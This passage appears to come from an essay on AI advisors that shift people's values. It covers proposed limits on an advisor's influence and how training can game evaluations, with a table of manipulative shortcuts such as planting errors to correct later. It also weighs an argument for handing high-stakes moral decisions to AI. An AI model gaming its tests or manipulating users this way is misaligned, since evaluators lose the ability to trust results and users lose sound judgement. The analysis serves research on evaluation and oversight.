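In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran take a more mathematical approach. They propose three constraints besides the limits on inner conflict and later dissatisfaction. The advisor must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. And it may move their preferences only a limited distance from a baseline, such as the preferences they would have developed with minimal intervention or with a human tutor.

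The limit on influence is the most distinctive of these, but as written it has two problems. Kanwal and Tran describe one part as a cap on how fast preferences may shift, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. Suppose Ana would have stayed at 40 on the earlier scale from family (0) to strangers (100). A cap of 2 points would forbid any advice expected to take her past 42, even if she argued everything through over ten years.

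The formula also compares average outcomes. Suppose Ana starts at 50 and would stay there if left alone. An advisor tosses a coin and gives her either only the argument from distance, which takes her to 100, or only the argument from loyalty, which takes her to 0. Her expected position is still 50, so by this formula the advisor has no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

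Even a corrected limit would measure how far Ana moved, and she moved equally far in all three versions of her year. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They don't specify the size of any limit or report any experiment with users.

### Training an advisor to pass the tests

Any of these tests could become less informative if developers train advisors to pass it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) imagines recommender systems trained to serve people's considered values and win their long-term endorsement, instead of driving short-term engagement. That is probably a better target than clicks. But an advisor could win Ana's long-term endorsement by helping her find values she can stand by, or by making her loyal to whatever it taught her. Both would score equally well,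 and other measures have similar shortcuts:

| What training rewards | A way to score well without improving anyone's values |
|---|---|
| Approval months later | Teach people to see their old values as childish |
| Reasons that people can restate | Drill them in a short, memorable argument |
| Consistency | Talk them out of whatever conflicts with their strongest opinion |
| Corrected errors | Introduce small errors early and correct them later |
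| Hearing the opposite case | Present it accurately but dully |

This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train an advisor by trying many styles of conversation and keeping those that score best, they will also keep shortcuts that raise the score. More people will then pass, but passing will be weaker evidence that their values improved, just as persuading people is weaker evidence for a view when an advisor can argue well for any side.

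The damage isn't inevitable, since the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to encourage answers that take judgement away from users. But the choice of target still matters. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise chatbots whose measure of success is a move towards the middle of an opinion scale, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, grown tired or simply deferred. Their own tool is open to a similar objection, because it assesses users' "epistemic humility" from the transcript, and a version trained to raise that assessment might teach people to sound humble.

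Outside evaluators can help by keeping their tests secret and changing the cases. They also need to know how many versions a company has tried. If each version of a bad advisor has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the company submits 20 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%.

### Accepting manipulation or blocking improvement

Stricter testing keeps out more bad changes but also more good ones. Suppose a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, and a bad one has a 30% chance. Requiring all five passes lets through 0.2% of the bad changes and 33% of the good ones. Requiring at least three lets through 16% of the bad and 94% of the good.

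The right rule depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a bad change does four times as much harm as blocking a good one, Ana should accept a change only when it is more than 80% likely to be an improvement. A company has reason to be stricter than Ana because its advisor talks to millions of people.

Blocking improvements also harms other people. If the man in the earlier example is never talked out of his contempt, his neighbours have to live with it. If strangers matter as much as Ana now thinks, they lose the help she withholds while she doubts her new values. She can reduce the risk of error either way by acting on those values in ways she can undo, for example by changing this year's donations but not her will.

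### Handing moral decisions to AI

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) worries much more about blocked improvement. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, the writer argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The writer also argues that the systems' values should change as they reflect, since locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans could make today's errors permanent. The essay compares handing decisions to AI with representative democracy, in which voters already hand decisions to others.

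The hand-off would come only after strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, success with lower-stakes decisions, and a period in which people make major decisions mostly in consultation with AI. The systems should also be good at philosophy, and change their stable preferences only for good reasons. Someone then has to judge whether an AI system's values improved or merely changed, which is as hard as judging Ana's. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks. These could assess the quality of arguments, but philosophers disagree about many of the conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog also wants the systems to hold some moral views that no people hold, and we can't tell whether such a view is a discovery or a mistake by checking it against human judgement.

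If there are no moral facts, the systems would act like a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the share of ideally reflective humans who would accept it. Those shares could depend on how people reflect, including the order in which they hear the arguments.

The essay's case depends on how much is at stake. Its author guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable theories has less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that an unguided future has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Say the best future is worth 100 and the unguided one 1. If a failed hand-off is worth 0, the hand-off is worth trying if its chance of reaching the best future is above 1%. If a failed hand-off is worth −100, that chance has to be above 50.5%. So even someone who accepts these guesses needs to know how bad a failure could be.

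Others want people to keep making the judgement themselves, even if AI systems become very good at it. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses the "Choice Engine" proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which corrects for a person's biases and steers them towards what it calculates they really want. They can still choose anything, but the system is right so often that overriding it starts to feel like pride. The essay presents the system's success as the greatest danger. Lang agrees with Queloz that AI may help people bear the burden of agency but shouldn't relieve them of it.

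The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how wise AI systems will become, and partly about whether judging for oneself matters apart from the results. More capable systems could settle only the first disagreement. As a compromise, Ana might let an AI system allocate her donations for a year while keeping the right to take the job back. To use that right well, she would have to notice when the system was choosing badly, and a year without practice could make her worse at that.
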